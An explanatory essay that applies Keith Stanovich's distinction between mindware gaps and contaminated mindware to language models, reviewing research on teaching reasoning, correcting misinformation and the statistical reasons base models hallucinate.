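# Mindware gaps and contaminated mindware in language models: two sources of false belief and their remedies

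## What are mindware gaps and contaminated mindware?

Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, uses the concepts of mindware gaps and contaminated mindware to explain why people who score well on intelligence tests still hold false beliefs and make poor decisions. A person has a mindware gap when they never learned a tool of thought that a problem requires, such as the rules of probability. Contaminated mindware is something a person has learned that causes the error, as when a juror decides a case by astrology.

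The distinction may also apply to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Models learn most of what they know from text that people wrote. That text omits a lot and contains many falsehoods, and either defect can lead a model to say something untrue. Whether the same remedy works for both is an open question. No published study appears to apply Stanovich's two categories together to language models, so the comparison is still an untested analogy.

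### Mindware and rationality

David Perkins, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, coined the word "mindware". It covers the rules, knowledge, procedures and strategies that a thinker can retrieve from memory to make a decision or solve a problem. In *Interview with Keith Stanovich* (Visser, 2009), Stanovich explained that Perkins meant the word to echo "software". Two people with equally quick minds can reason very differently if only one has taken a statistics course.

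Mindware includes Bayes' theorem and the simple habit of telling oneself to "think of the opposite" before settling on an answer. It also includes a person's opinions and beliefs about the world, since people draw on them whenever they reason.

Stanovich judges mindware by two standards. Epistemic rationality is how well a person's beliefs match the world. Instrumental rationality is whether a person acts to get what they most want with the means they have. The two are connected because someone who acts on a false belief will often miss their goal.

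Intelligence tests measure neither standard directly. In *Rational and Irrational Thought* (Scientific American, 2009), Stanovich describes coining the term "dysrationalia", by analogy with dyslexia, for the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. *How to Think Rationally about World Problems* (Stanovich, 2018) illustrates the point with a thought experiment from the psychologist Jonathan Baron, in which everyone in North America takes a harmless pill at bedtime and wakes with a larger working memory. Stanovich expects they would keep using the same ineffective medical treatments and making the same poor financial decisions, only faster.

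Stanovich bases this on a model of the mind with three parts. The autonomous mind produces quick, automatic responses. The reflective mind is the disposition to notice that such a response may be wrong and to start looking for a better one. The algorithmic mind is the capacity to suppress the automatic response during that search. The search also needs material, which is called mindware. A person can therefore go wrong by never starting the search (cognitive miserliness), by lacking the material for it (a mindware gap), or by using bad material (contaminated mindware).

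Stanovich developed the scheme with Maggie Toplak and Richard West. *The development of rational thought* (Stanovich, Toplak and West, 2008) sets out a taxonomy of heuristics (mental shortcuts) and biases (systematic errors). Stanovich's 2009 book *What Intelligence Tests Miss* has one chapter on mindware gaps and the next on contaminated mindware.

### Mindware gaps

Stanovich's standard example of a gap uses a medical test. Suppose a syndrome affects one person in 1,000. A test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 percent of people without the syndrome. A doctor tests a randomly chosen person, and the result is positive. What is the chance that this person has the syndrome?

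The most common answer is 95 percent. The correct answer is about 2 percent, and the easiest way to see this is to count people. Among 1,000 people, one has the syndrome and tests positive. Of the other 999, 5 percent, or about 50, test positive as well. That makes 51 positive results and one real case. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same figure:

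P(syndrome | positive) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

The test correctly clears 95 percent of healthy people, and a solver who answers 95 percent mistakes that figure for the chance that a person who tests positive is ill. The solver leaves out the base rate, which is the share of people who have the syndrome. If one person in ten had it, a positive result would mean a 69 percent chance of illness. Concentrating harder does little to help someone who has never learned about base rates, and even highly intelligent people may not have. Stanovich cites studies that found neglect of base rates among medical personnel, lawyers, stockbrokers, sportswriters, economists and meteorologists.

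A gap in scientific thinking appears in another of his problems. An experiment on a new treatment produces these results:

| | Improved | Did not improve | Share who improved |
|--|--|--|--|
| Treated | 200 | 75 | 200 / 275 = 72.7% |
| Not treated | 50 | 15 | 50 / 65 = 76.9% |

Did the treatment work? Most people say yes. They see 200 patients who got better, and they see that among the treated far more improved than did not. The tool they lack is the comparison with a control group. Untreated patients improved slightly more often, so the figures offer no reason to credit the treatment with anything. (With only 65 untreated patients, the difference of four percentage points is also too small to show that the treatment did harm.)

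A mindware gap can be a missing procedure. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, K, 8 and 5, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. About 90 percent of people get it wrong, and the most common wrong answer is A and 8. Turning over the 8 cannot refute the rule, because the rule does not say what must be behind an even number. Solvers should turn over the 5 instead, because a vowel on its back would refute the rule. They look for cases that would confirm the rule, and Stanovich holds that most people need to learn to look for cases that would refute it.

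These gaps have consequences outside the laboratory. *A Taxonomy of Bias*, Kaj Sotala's summary of the 2009 book, recounts one of Stanovich's cases, in which a pediatrician testified in court that the odds against two infant deaths from natural causes in one family were 73 million to 1. The figure comes from multiplying the odds for a single death by themselves, which assumes that nothing in a family's genes or home could make a second death more likely. The pediatrician was missing the basic rule that probabilities can be multiplied this way only when the events are independent.

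In Orbiter's *Why Do Smart People Do Dumb Things?*, Stanovich says he considers gaps the most common mindware problem. In Big Questions Online's *How Can Science Help Us Make Better Choices?*, he finds them in probability, scientific method, causal reasoning, logic, knowledge of risks, practical numeracy and financial literacy. He thinks it is quite possible for an intelligent person to go through school without learning any of this.

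### Contaminated mindware

In their article *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West (2014) divide the knowledge that affects rational thought into "crystallised facilitators", which support it, and "crystallised inhibitors", which impede it. Their example of an inhibitor is astrology. People who believe in astrology have a wrong theory of personality rather than no theory at all.

*Contaminated Mindware* (2016), a chapter of *The Rationality Quotient* by Stanovich, West and Toplak, defines acquired mindware as contaminated when it directly causes irrational actions that thwart a person's goals. The book presents a 20-part test, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART). Four of the parts measure contaminated mindware in the form of superstitious thinking, antiscience attitudes, conspiracy beliefs and dysfunctional personal beliefs. *An Examination of the Structure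 and Common Correlates of Three Domains* (Rizeq, 2019) adds that some of these beliefs may stop people from reflecting and considering alternatives, a point Stanovich also stresses.

The most dramatic example is Albania in the 1990s, where pyramid schemes promised large returns and paid early investors with money from later ones. According to Stanovich's book, half of the adult population fell victim to them; other estimates are that two-thirds of all Albanians invested. In 1996 the schemes owed their investors about half of the country's annual output. When they collapsed, the government fell, and more than 2,000 people died in the fighting that followed.

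Ignorance explains part of this. An investor who worked out how many new investors each round of payments required would have seen that the supply must run out. But the investors had also acquired the belief that the schemes were a sound way to grow rich, and for a while experience seemed to confirm it, because neighbors who had put money in did get money back.

Recovered-memory therapy relied on a bad rule about what to trust. In the 1980s some psychotherapists came to believe they could uncover repressed memories of childhood sexual abuse. According to *A Taxonomy of Bias*, this idea spread through professional contacts without evidence that it was correct. Patients who had entered therapy with no memory of abuse began to describe elaborate rituals with satanic overtones. Their therapists looked for no independent evidence and followed the rule that if a patient thought she had been abused,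 she had been. Courts convicted several people of abuse on that basis.

This rule shows how contaminated mindware can resist evaluation. It made the patient's conviction the only test of the theory, but the therapy helped produce that conviction, so every session could count as a success. Sotala notes that gaps also played a part here, as they did in Albania. A therapist with a better grasp of scientific method might have asked what result would have counted against the theory. Real cases often involve both gaps and contaminated mindware. However, teaching the therapist scientific method would still leave the false theory in place, at least until the therapist applied the method to it.

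Stanovich uses the theory of memes to explain why people acquire mindware that harms them. Memes are units of culture that people copy from one another, roughly as organisms copy genes. He gives four reasons why a piece of mindware may spread. It may help the people who hold it, suit their evolved dispositions, lead them to have more children who then learn it, or simply have properties that make people pass it on. For example, people forward chain letters that threaten misfortune to anyone who breaks the chain, even though the letters are false and useless to them. Stanovich considers the first three reasons relatively uncontroversial and bases his account of contaminated mindware on the fourth.

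The same theory accounts for resistance to criticism, because beliefs tend to last longer if they discourage people from checking them. Some beliefs are unfalsifiable. Others include the doctrine that faith without evidence is a virtue, resemble useful knowledge closely enough to be mistaken for it, or lead believers to attack anyone who objects. A belief can also make testing it seem too dangerous. For example, some groups that practice female genital mutilation believe that a baby will die if its head touches the clitoris during birth, and few parents would risk a child's life to find out.

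Stanovich also claims that contaminated mindware can attract intelligent people as much as anyone, or more, because it is often rather complicated. According to Popular Science's *Why the smartest people can make the dumbest mistakes*, Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes, firmly believed in spiritualism and attended five or six séances a week. Stanovich cites a survey of a Canadian branch of Mensa, the club for people with very high IQ scores, in which 44 percent of members believed in astrology, 51 percent in biorhythms (fixed cycles that supposedly govern a person's abilities from birth) and 56 percent in extraterrestrial visitors.

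The survey is limited evidence because people choose to join Mensa, and those who do may differ from other intelligent people in ways that make fringe beliefs more likely. It still shows that people with high IQs can hold such beliefs, which is enough for the argument about dysrationalia, but it doesn't show that intelligence makes people more susceptible to them.

Someone also has to decide which beliefs count as contaminated mindware. The CART scores every conspiracy belief as a defect, but in an interview, *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, Stanovich has second thoughts about this because real conspiracies occur regularly and a rational person should suspect some.

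### Having the right tool and not using it

Many errors have nothing to do with what a person has learned. Stanovich calls people "cognitive misers" because they tend to think in whatever way takes the least effort, even when they could use a more accurate one. He illustrates this with a puzzle from the computer scientist Hector Levesque. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person?

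More than 80 percent of people say the answer cannot be determined, because they aren't told whether Anne is married. But the answer is yes either way. If Anne is married, she is a married person looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack is a married person looking at her. The error is a failure of effort rather than a mindware gap, because most people already know how to check both possibilities and can do so when told to, or when "cannot be determined" is removed from the options.

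A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately say that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents. Large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got this and similar problems wrong, though they almost certainly knew the arithmetic.

People may also apply a rule they know in one case but not in another. Stanovich and West told a group of Americans that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78.4 percent wanted to ban its sale in the United States. A different group read the same statistic about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51.4 percent thought Germany should ban its sale. Stanovich calls this my-side bias and counts it among the habits of the cognitive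 miser.

Stanovich told Visser that miserliness and mindware gaps lie on a continuum. Someone who has practiced a rule thoroughly can use it to override a tempting first answer. If they only half remember the rule, they may fail to override that answer, and it becomes hard to say whether they neglected to use the rule or never properly learned it. When the rule is learned poorly enough, the error counts as a mindware gap.

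### How far intelligence protects

These distinctions matter because a high IQ makes people only somewhat less likely to lack the right mindware or fail to use it. In his Scientific American article, Stanovich reports correlations of 0.20 to 0.30 between IQ and avoiding miserliness, and of 0.25 to 0.35 between IQ and having sufficient mindware. Squaring these correlations shows that differences in IQ account for 4 to 9 percent of the variation in avoiding miserliness and 6 to 12 percent of the variation in having sufficient mindware. The article gives no comparable figure for contaminated mindware.

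Later figures are less favorable to Stanovich's thesis. In *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, he puts the correlation with cognitive ability at 0.45 to 0.55 for several parts of the CART, including probabilistic and scientific reasoning. Cognitive ability therefore accounts for 20 to 30 percent of the variation in scores on these parts, which cover the mindware needed for the disease and treatment problems. Intelligent people evidently acquire this mindware more often than the earlier figures suggested. However, Stanovich finds no correlation between intelligence and my-side bias. These findings support a weaker form of the general claim, that a capable mind is less likely to have certain gaps but its capability does not show that its knowledge is complete or sound.

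### From people to language models

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its developers first assemble an enormous body of text, called a training corpus. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of each text in the corpus, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its predictions more accurate. The model acquires knowledge of subjects such as medicine and probability because that knowledge improves its predictions, without anyone entering facts one by one. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as helpful answers to questions. A finished model can also use documents that a user gives it during a task, but this does not change its internal numbers.

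Philosophers disagree about whether language models have mental lives, and *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines arguments meant to debunk the idea that they do. The comparison with mindware doesn't depend on settling this question. Here, a model "believes" a claim if it asserts the claim, reasons from it and acts on it consistently across differently worded tasks, whether or not it experiences anything. A single answer is therefore not enough to establish belief. For example, a model that calls a quack remedy effective in reply to one question, but leaves it out when drafting a treatment plan, does not believe in the remedy in this sense.

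Each of Stanovich's sources of error has a possible counterpart in language models. The counterpart of a mindware gap is an omission, a fact or method that the model never learned because the training corpus contained little or nothing about it. The counterpart of contaminated mindware is an absorbed falsehood. The model learned a false claim, or a bad rule about which sources to trust, because many texts in the corpus treated the claim as true or relied on the rule. The counterpart of cognitive miserliness is unused knowledge. The model has learned the right method and can produce it when asked directly, but answers without applying it. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) presents one of several existing tests of rational thinking in models, but a low score does not by itself identify the cause.

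The analogy is worth taking seriously because, if ideas can spread among people by being easy to repeat rather than by being true, the same ideas should appear often in a corpus of human writing. A model learns from how often things appear and in what context, so it would inherit some of these ideas. The analogy also calls for caution, because a person who joins a pyramid scheme may never come across the case against it, whereas a large corpus usually contains both the falsehood and its refutation. Human believers also have pride, money and friendships at stake, which help to keep a belief in place. Whether a false belief in a model resists correction in a similar way is an empirical question.

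The disease problem shows why the categories are worth separating. A model that answers 95 percent may never have learned about base rates, may have learned from many pages that worked such problems incorrectly, or may be able to state Bayes' theorem perfectly but have failed to use it. The wrong answer is the same in each case, but more pages about Bayes' theorem would be an obvious remedy only in the first.

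## Do the two problems need different teaching in people?

Psychologists have mostly studied how to teach missing rules and how to correct false beliefs in separate experiments, but their results suggest that the two problems need somewhat different teaching. People who lack a rule of statistics can learn it from a general lesson that doesn't address what they already think. But people who hold a false belief often keep relying on it, even after someone tells them it is false. A correction works better if it explains why the claim is wrong and offers an alternative explanation.

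### Teaching statistics and method

In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people the law of large numbers, which holds that a large random sample is usually a better guide to a population than a small one. Their first experiment involved 347 adults and high school students in New Jersey. In one test problem, an old man who has played two slot machines for years tells a traveler which one pays better. The traveler plays each for a couple of minutes, does better on the other machine, and decides the old man is wrong. A good statistical answer is that a few minutes of play is a tiny sample compared with the old man's.

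Some participants read a four-page explanation of the rule and watched the experimenter draw samples from an urn of red and blue gumballs. Some studied three worked examples instead, and others did both in a session of about 25 minutes. One comparison group received nothing, and another received a one-sentence reminder of the rule with a brief example.

| Training | Answers that used statistical ideas | Share of those answers that used them well |
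|--|--|--|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| Reminder only | 44% | 58% |
| Explanation of the rule | 56% | 67% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Both | 64% | 71% |

The reminder made no reliable difference. If participants had known the rule well but not thought of it, a reminder should have helped, so the training probably gave them something they lacked.

The gains also carried over to new topics. The worked examples all concerned things that can be measured, such as sports results, yet participants improved just as much on problems about personal impressions, such as choosing a college. The training also caused a little overuse. On three problems where the sample was large enough, about 16 percent of trained participants wrongly objected to the sample size, compared with 10 percent of untrained participants.

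Another experiment separates knowing a rule from noticing that it applies. Fong and colleagues asked why a businesswoman who returns to a restaurant after a superb first meal is usually disappointed. The statistical answer is that the first meal was partly luck. Only 5 percent of college students with no training in statistics gave a statistical answer, compared with 80 percent of scientists at a research laboratory. In a second version, a businessman in Japan chooses his meals by dropping a pencil on a menu he can't read. This hint about chance helped students use what they knew, raising their figure to 50 percent. But it did not make their statistical answers any better, because they still knew too little. Only about 10 percent of those answers were good, compared with almost 80 percent of the scientists'.

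Participants in the first experiment took the test right after the lesson, which may have inflated their scores. Fong and colleagues therefore telephoned 193 men taking a statistics course at the University of Michigan, half in the first week of term and half in the last, and pretended to be running a sports survey. One question asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. The share who gave a statistical answer rose from 16 to 37 percent, but most students still overlooked luck at the end of the course. A question about batting averages showed a similar gain, and two other questions showed none.

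Which reasoning skills people gain depends on which rules their subject teaches. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett tested graduate students when they arrived and again two years later. Students of psychology and medicine improved at statistical and methodological reasoning, but students of law and chemistry did not (only 18 chemists took the second test). Law students did get better at reasoning about "if-then" rules, which are common in contracts.

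Lehman and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on problems like Wason's four-card task. A full course in formal logic did not help people solve them, but brief instruction in how obligations work did. The logic course covered the rule the problems require, but people evidently couldn't use it in that form. In *Teaching reasoning* (1987), Nisbett, Fong and colleagues concluded that psychologists had been too pessimistic about teaching people to reason, partly because they had misidentified the rules people naturally use.

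*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomized trials with 10,941 students. On average, training improved scores by 0.26 standard deviations, which puts the typical trained student ahead of about 60 percent of untrained ones. Every trial had a high or unclear risk of bias, and it is uncertain whether the gains last outside the classroom.

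Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, report much larger gains from a semester-long course. They compared 113 students in critical thinking classes with 284 in other philosophy classes. Students rated how strongly some facts supported a conclusion, on a scale from 1 to 7. The facts barely supported it, so lower ratings were more accurate. On a problem about sunk costs (money or effort that can't be recovered), the trained students' average rating fell from 5.4 to 1.4, while the comparison group's stayed at about 5.5. The groups differed by at least 0.9 standard deviations on four of the five biases. On the fifth, the gambler's fallacy, students had done well from the start.

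The improvement was still large 16 months later, but only 28 of the trained students took that test. Students had also chosen their own classes, and one of the researchers taught the training course. These weaknesses make the exact size of the effect uncertain, but they are very unlikely to explain all of it.

The course may have done more than fill gaps. Students usually accepted each rule as soon as they saw an easy case, and spent the rest of the semester learning to recognize harder ones. Bishop and colleagues suspect that this practice made the difference. Fong and colleagues likewise warn that short lessons may help only with problems that some untrained people can already solve. Both points fit Stanovich's view that missing and unused rules lie on a continuum, and they suggest that someone who half knows a rule needs practice as much as explanation.

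### What a correction leaves behind

Misinformation can go on shaping people's reasoning after they have accepted that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual experiment. Participants read a report that arson probably caused a fire, and then read that it did not. When the researchers ask what the authorities should do next, participants often still reason as if there were an arsonist, including some who can recall the correction.

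The two main explanations both start from the finding that a correction does not erase the original claim from memory. One is that people never connect the correction firmly enough to the claim. The other is that they store the correction, but the familiar claim comes to mind easily while the correction takes effort to recall. There is evidence for each, and both could be true.

Either account explains why a detailed refutation works better than a plain retraction. Someone told only that arson did not cause the fire has no other explanation for it and can still fall back on arson. Telling them the actual cause gives them a replacement. Removing contaminated mindware can therefore create a mindware gap, which the correction has to fill.

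Ecker and colleagues recommend that a writer refuting a false claim first state the fact, then warn that a false claim is coming, repeat the claim once, explain why it is wrong, and end with the fact again. The writer should repeat the claim only once because people tend to believe what sounds familiar. A refutation usually weakens the false belief without removing it, and the effect may fade, so people may need to hear the refutation more than once.

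Many campaigns against misinformation have followed the information deficit model, which assumes that people believe false things because they lack the facts or don't understand them. This amounts to treating every false belief as a mindware gap. But some people reject vaccines even though they know that scientists recommend them. Ecker and colleagues attribute this to fear, distrust and the wish to protect an identity. Still, they report growing agreement that corrections usually do some good even when they contradict a person's worldview.

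The average effect of corrections is disputed. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, challenge a meta-analysis of 75 studies that found an effect of only 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Chan and Albarracin (2025), who conducted the meta-analysis, have replied. Conspiracy beliefs appear to be about as hard to change. According to PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, a meta-analysis of 273 results found that attempts to reduce them had a small average effect of 0.16.

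Counterevidence chosen for the individual seems to work better. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which answered each person with evidence against that theory. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated. The dialogues reduced belief in the theory by about 20 percent. The effect was still there two months later, and people also became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories they had not discussed.

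The journal *Science* later attached an expression of concern to the paper because, as Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their rules for screening participants inconsistently. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data on 2,044 participants, and the reduction in belief was still about 20 percent. A belief rated 80 out of 100 would fall to about 64, so people's beliefs usually weakened but did not disappear.

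Follow-up work suggests that the effect does not depend on one way of running the conversation. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the dialogue in a study of 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues attribute the effect to the facts that the model presents. Some of these researchers also ran the original study, so this is not independent confirmation.

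If the facts themselves are persuasive, the information deficit model was partly right. Conspiracy believers can lack facts, and some change their minds when they learn them. But those facts rebutted the particular theory each person believed, whereas the lesson about gumballs worked without anyone asking what the participants already thought about samples.

The two sets of numbers can't show which problem is easier to fix, because teaching experiments mostly score answers to reasoning problems, while experiments on conspiracy beliefs measure confidence in a claim. A direct test would try both a general lesson and a targeted refutation on people who lack an idea and on people who hold a false one.

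### Two similar distinctions

Other researchers have made much the same distinction without using the word "mindware". In *Three Types of Conceptual Change* (2008), the psychologist Michelene Chi distinguishes adding to what a student knows from changing it. A student who has never heard of the heart's valves only has to learn about them, but one who thinks the heart, rather than the lungs, puts oxygen into the blood has to give up that idea.

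Chi holds that teachers can often correct a single false belief by refuting it directly. Some misconceptions are harder to correct because the student has put a thing in the wrong category. For example, many students think of heat as a substance that flows from one object to another, when it is a process involving the motion of molecules. Refuting individual statements about heat does little good if the student has no suitable category for it. This kind of misconception can therefore persist because of a gap in the student's knowledge, and the teacher has to fill that gap first by supplying the category.

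In *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship* (2000), the political scientist James Kuklinski and colleagues make a related distinction between uninformed people, who have no belief about a factual question, and misinformed people, who confidently hold a wrong one. In a survey about welfare in Illinois, the people with the least accurate beliefs tended to be the most confident. Such people have little reason to look for a correction, whereas people who know they lack the answer may welcome it.

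Uninformed and misinformed people can give the same wrong answer to a survey question, since the uninformed sometimes guess. A researcher who only counts errors can't tell the two groups apart, but asking people how sure they are is a simple way to start.

### Objections to the distinction

Stanovich puts some errors in both categories. One, according to *A Taxonomy of Bias*, is blindness to one's own bias. People assume they would notice any bias of their own by looking inward. This assumption is a false theory about the mind, and it goes with ignorance of how bias works. If one error can have both causes, the categories describe causes of error rather than separate kinds of error.

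That is a reasonable way to use them, and in this case the two remedies may coincide, because an accurate account of bias both supplies the missing knowledge and contradicts the false theory. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) gave people a single session with a computer game or a video that covered several biases, including this one. They found medium to large improvements, which Bishop and colleagues report were still present two months later. The distinction matters more when the missing tool is general and the false belief is specific, as when someone who knows little about scientific method believes in astrology.

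A more serious objection is that contamination might be only a symptom of gaps. People who never learned how to test a claim will accept pseudoscience, so teaching scientific method might deal with both problems. Stanovich partly agrees. He told Visser that falsifiability, the principle that a scientific claim must be one that evidence could prove wrong, is "a wonderful inoculation" against many bad beliefs, and that high schools could teach students to recognize pseudoscience.

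Experiments on inoculation support this. Ecker and colleagues describe one in which people learned about a misleading technique that had been used to cast doubt on the harms of tobacco, and then resisted the same technique when it was used to cast doubt on climate change. Rizeq, Flora and Toplak (2021) found that paranormal beliefs, conspiracy beliefs and anti-science attitudes often occur in the same people, which would make sense if a shared weakness in reasoning made people prone to all three.

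However, knowledge alone doesn't protect people from believing falsehoods. Ecker and colleagues report that repeating the statement "deer meat is called veal" makes it more believable even to people who know that the right word is venison, and so have no gap on this point. Asking people to judge whether the statement is true when they first see it gives some protection, which suggests that they had the knowledge but weren't using it.

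It is also unclear whether warning people about false claims in advance always works better than correcting them afterward. One study of conspiracy theories about vaccines found that it did, but studies on other topics found the reverse. In a study of false claims about climate change, factual corrections worked better after people had read the claims than before, while explaining the faulty logic worked equally well either way. A reasoning tool can therefore help undo a false belief as well as prevent one, so the two remedies are less distinct than Stanovich's categories might suggest.

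Deciding which beliefs count as contaminated is also hard because Stanovich's two standards, whether a belief is true and whether it thwarts the person's goals, can conflict. A false belief may comfort someone without getting in the way of their goals. Critics may suspect that researchers apply the label to opinions they dislike.

Identifying a gap also requires a standard of correctness, since a person can only lack a rule if there is a correct one to learn. Lehman and colleagues defended their scoring by noting that experts in statistics and method agreed on the answers they counted as right, and that students with higher admissions scores gave those answers more often. The same approach works for false beliefs if researchers choose claims on which the evidence is clear, such as the false claim that vaccines cause autism.

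## How does missing knowledge become a false statement?

People sometimes guess when answering survey questions they know nothing about, and language models do the same. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when Kalai's birthday falls. AI researchers call such a plausible falsehood a hallucination.

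Kalai and colleagues prove mathematically that a language model would state falsehoods even if every sentence in its training corpus were true, because what the corpus leaves out creates gaps in the model's knowledge.

### Why true text is not enough

The proof concerns base models, which have been through pretraining but no later training. A base model could avoid stating falsehoods by answering "I don't know" to everything or by only repeating documents from its corpus. But pretraining aims to make the model match the whole range of text in the sources behind the corpus, including text that the corpus happens to lack. A model that does this has to produce new statements, and some will be false unless it can tell true statements from false ones.

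Kalai and colleagues turn this into a test of whether a model can tell true statements from false ones. Half of the test items are true statements from the same sources as the corpus, and half are falsehoods picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take the test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement counts as "valid" if its probability is above a cutoff, and as "error" otherwise. The cutoff is 1 divided by the number of plausible falsehoods.

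A model that rarely states falsehoods must give them little probability, so it will do well on the test. It follows that a model that does badly on the test must state falsehoods. In this sense, producing valid text is at least as hard as judging whether text is valid. The exact result, Corollary 1, is:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the chance that a statement the model produces is false.
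- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model misjudges ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid").
- |V| is the number of plausible statements that are valid, and |E| is the number that are errors.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between two shares: how much of the model's output, and how much of the real text, consists of statements that the model rates above the cutoff.

Suppose all the statements are about people's birthdays. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is 1/364. If the model misjudges a quarter of the test items and δ is 0.02, then err is at least 2 × 0.25 − 1/364 − 0.02, or about 0.48. At least about 48% of the birthdays it states are therefore false, although it judges three-quarters of the test items correctly.

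The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of failing the test. In one, the model rates a falsehood above the cutoff. The model then outputs that falsehood with a probability of more than 1/|E|, but the probability that it is the next test item is only half of 1/|E|, because all the falsehoods share half of the test equally. Mistakes of this kind are therefore at least twice as common in the output as in the test.

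In the other case, the model gives a true statement a probability below the cutoff. Suppose such statements make up 30 percent of the real text, and so 15 percent of the test. If δ is zero, 30 percent of the model's own output also falls below the cutoff. Almost none of that 30 percent can be true, since there are at most |V| true statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be false.

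If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the corpus, nothing there favors one date over another, so the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 99.7 percent. The bound is almost exact, because a random guess among 365 dates is also wrong 99.7 percent of the time.

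The result matters only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Pretraining penalizes a model for giving real text a low probability. If the model gave too much or too little probability to everything above the cutoff, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the penalty, and training tends to make such simple corrections. OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions show that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after later training. The bound does not constrain a model that always answers "I don't know", because real text seldom consists of that answer and the model's δ is therefore close to 1.

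### Facts that appear only once

A method from Alan Turing estimates how much a corpus is missing. The share of examples that appear exactly once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next example will be new.

A corpus might contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, 800 about people who come up repeatedly, such as Einstein, and 200 about people who come up once, perhaps in an obituary. By Turing's method, about 20 percent of further birthday statements from the same sources would be about someone new. A model that matches its sources will also give birthdays for new people about 20 percent of the time, and almost all of those dates will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues state that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the corpus, a base model should give false answers on at least 20 percent of such facts.

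The errors that the proof predicts are about people who never appear in the training data. The number of people mentioned only once is used to estimate how many such people there are. The proof would still hold for a model that correctly reproduced every fact in its training data, including those about people mentioned only once.

The full theorem also has correction terms. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

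err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr, the singleton rate, is the share of the N training examples that answer a question the corpus answers only once, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. (The 2 is there because "I don't know" also counts as valid.) With a singleton rate of 20 percent, 364 wrong dates and δ at zero, 100 million examples give a minimum error rate of about 18 percent. One million examples give only about 8 percent, so the simple 20 percent rule holds only for very large collections of facts. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than roughly the singleton rate, which means nobody could prove a much stronger bound in this setting.

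Miao and Kearns (2025) tested an earlier version of the theorem in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple language models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on sets of 10,000 movie records that each listed two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared once (the singleton rate) rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. This increase was half as steep as the singleton rate alone would suggest, which the theorem allows because miscalibration rose too.

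Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated their models by repeating some of the training examples. Repeating as few as 5 percent of the examples cut false output by up to 40 percent. The models learned no new facts but put more probability on the facts they already had.

### What the theorem assumes

The singleton bound applies to arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which a model can't work out from other facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts these with systematic facts, whose truth follows from rules. A model that has learned to add can answer a sum that wasn't in its training data, so a wrong answer suggests that the model lacks the method or didn't use it.

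Corollary 1 also covers statements that a model misjudges for reasons other than missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

The theorem also assumes that all the training text is true, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that people's questions resemble the ones in the corpus. None of this is realistic, but Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail.

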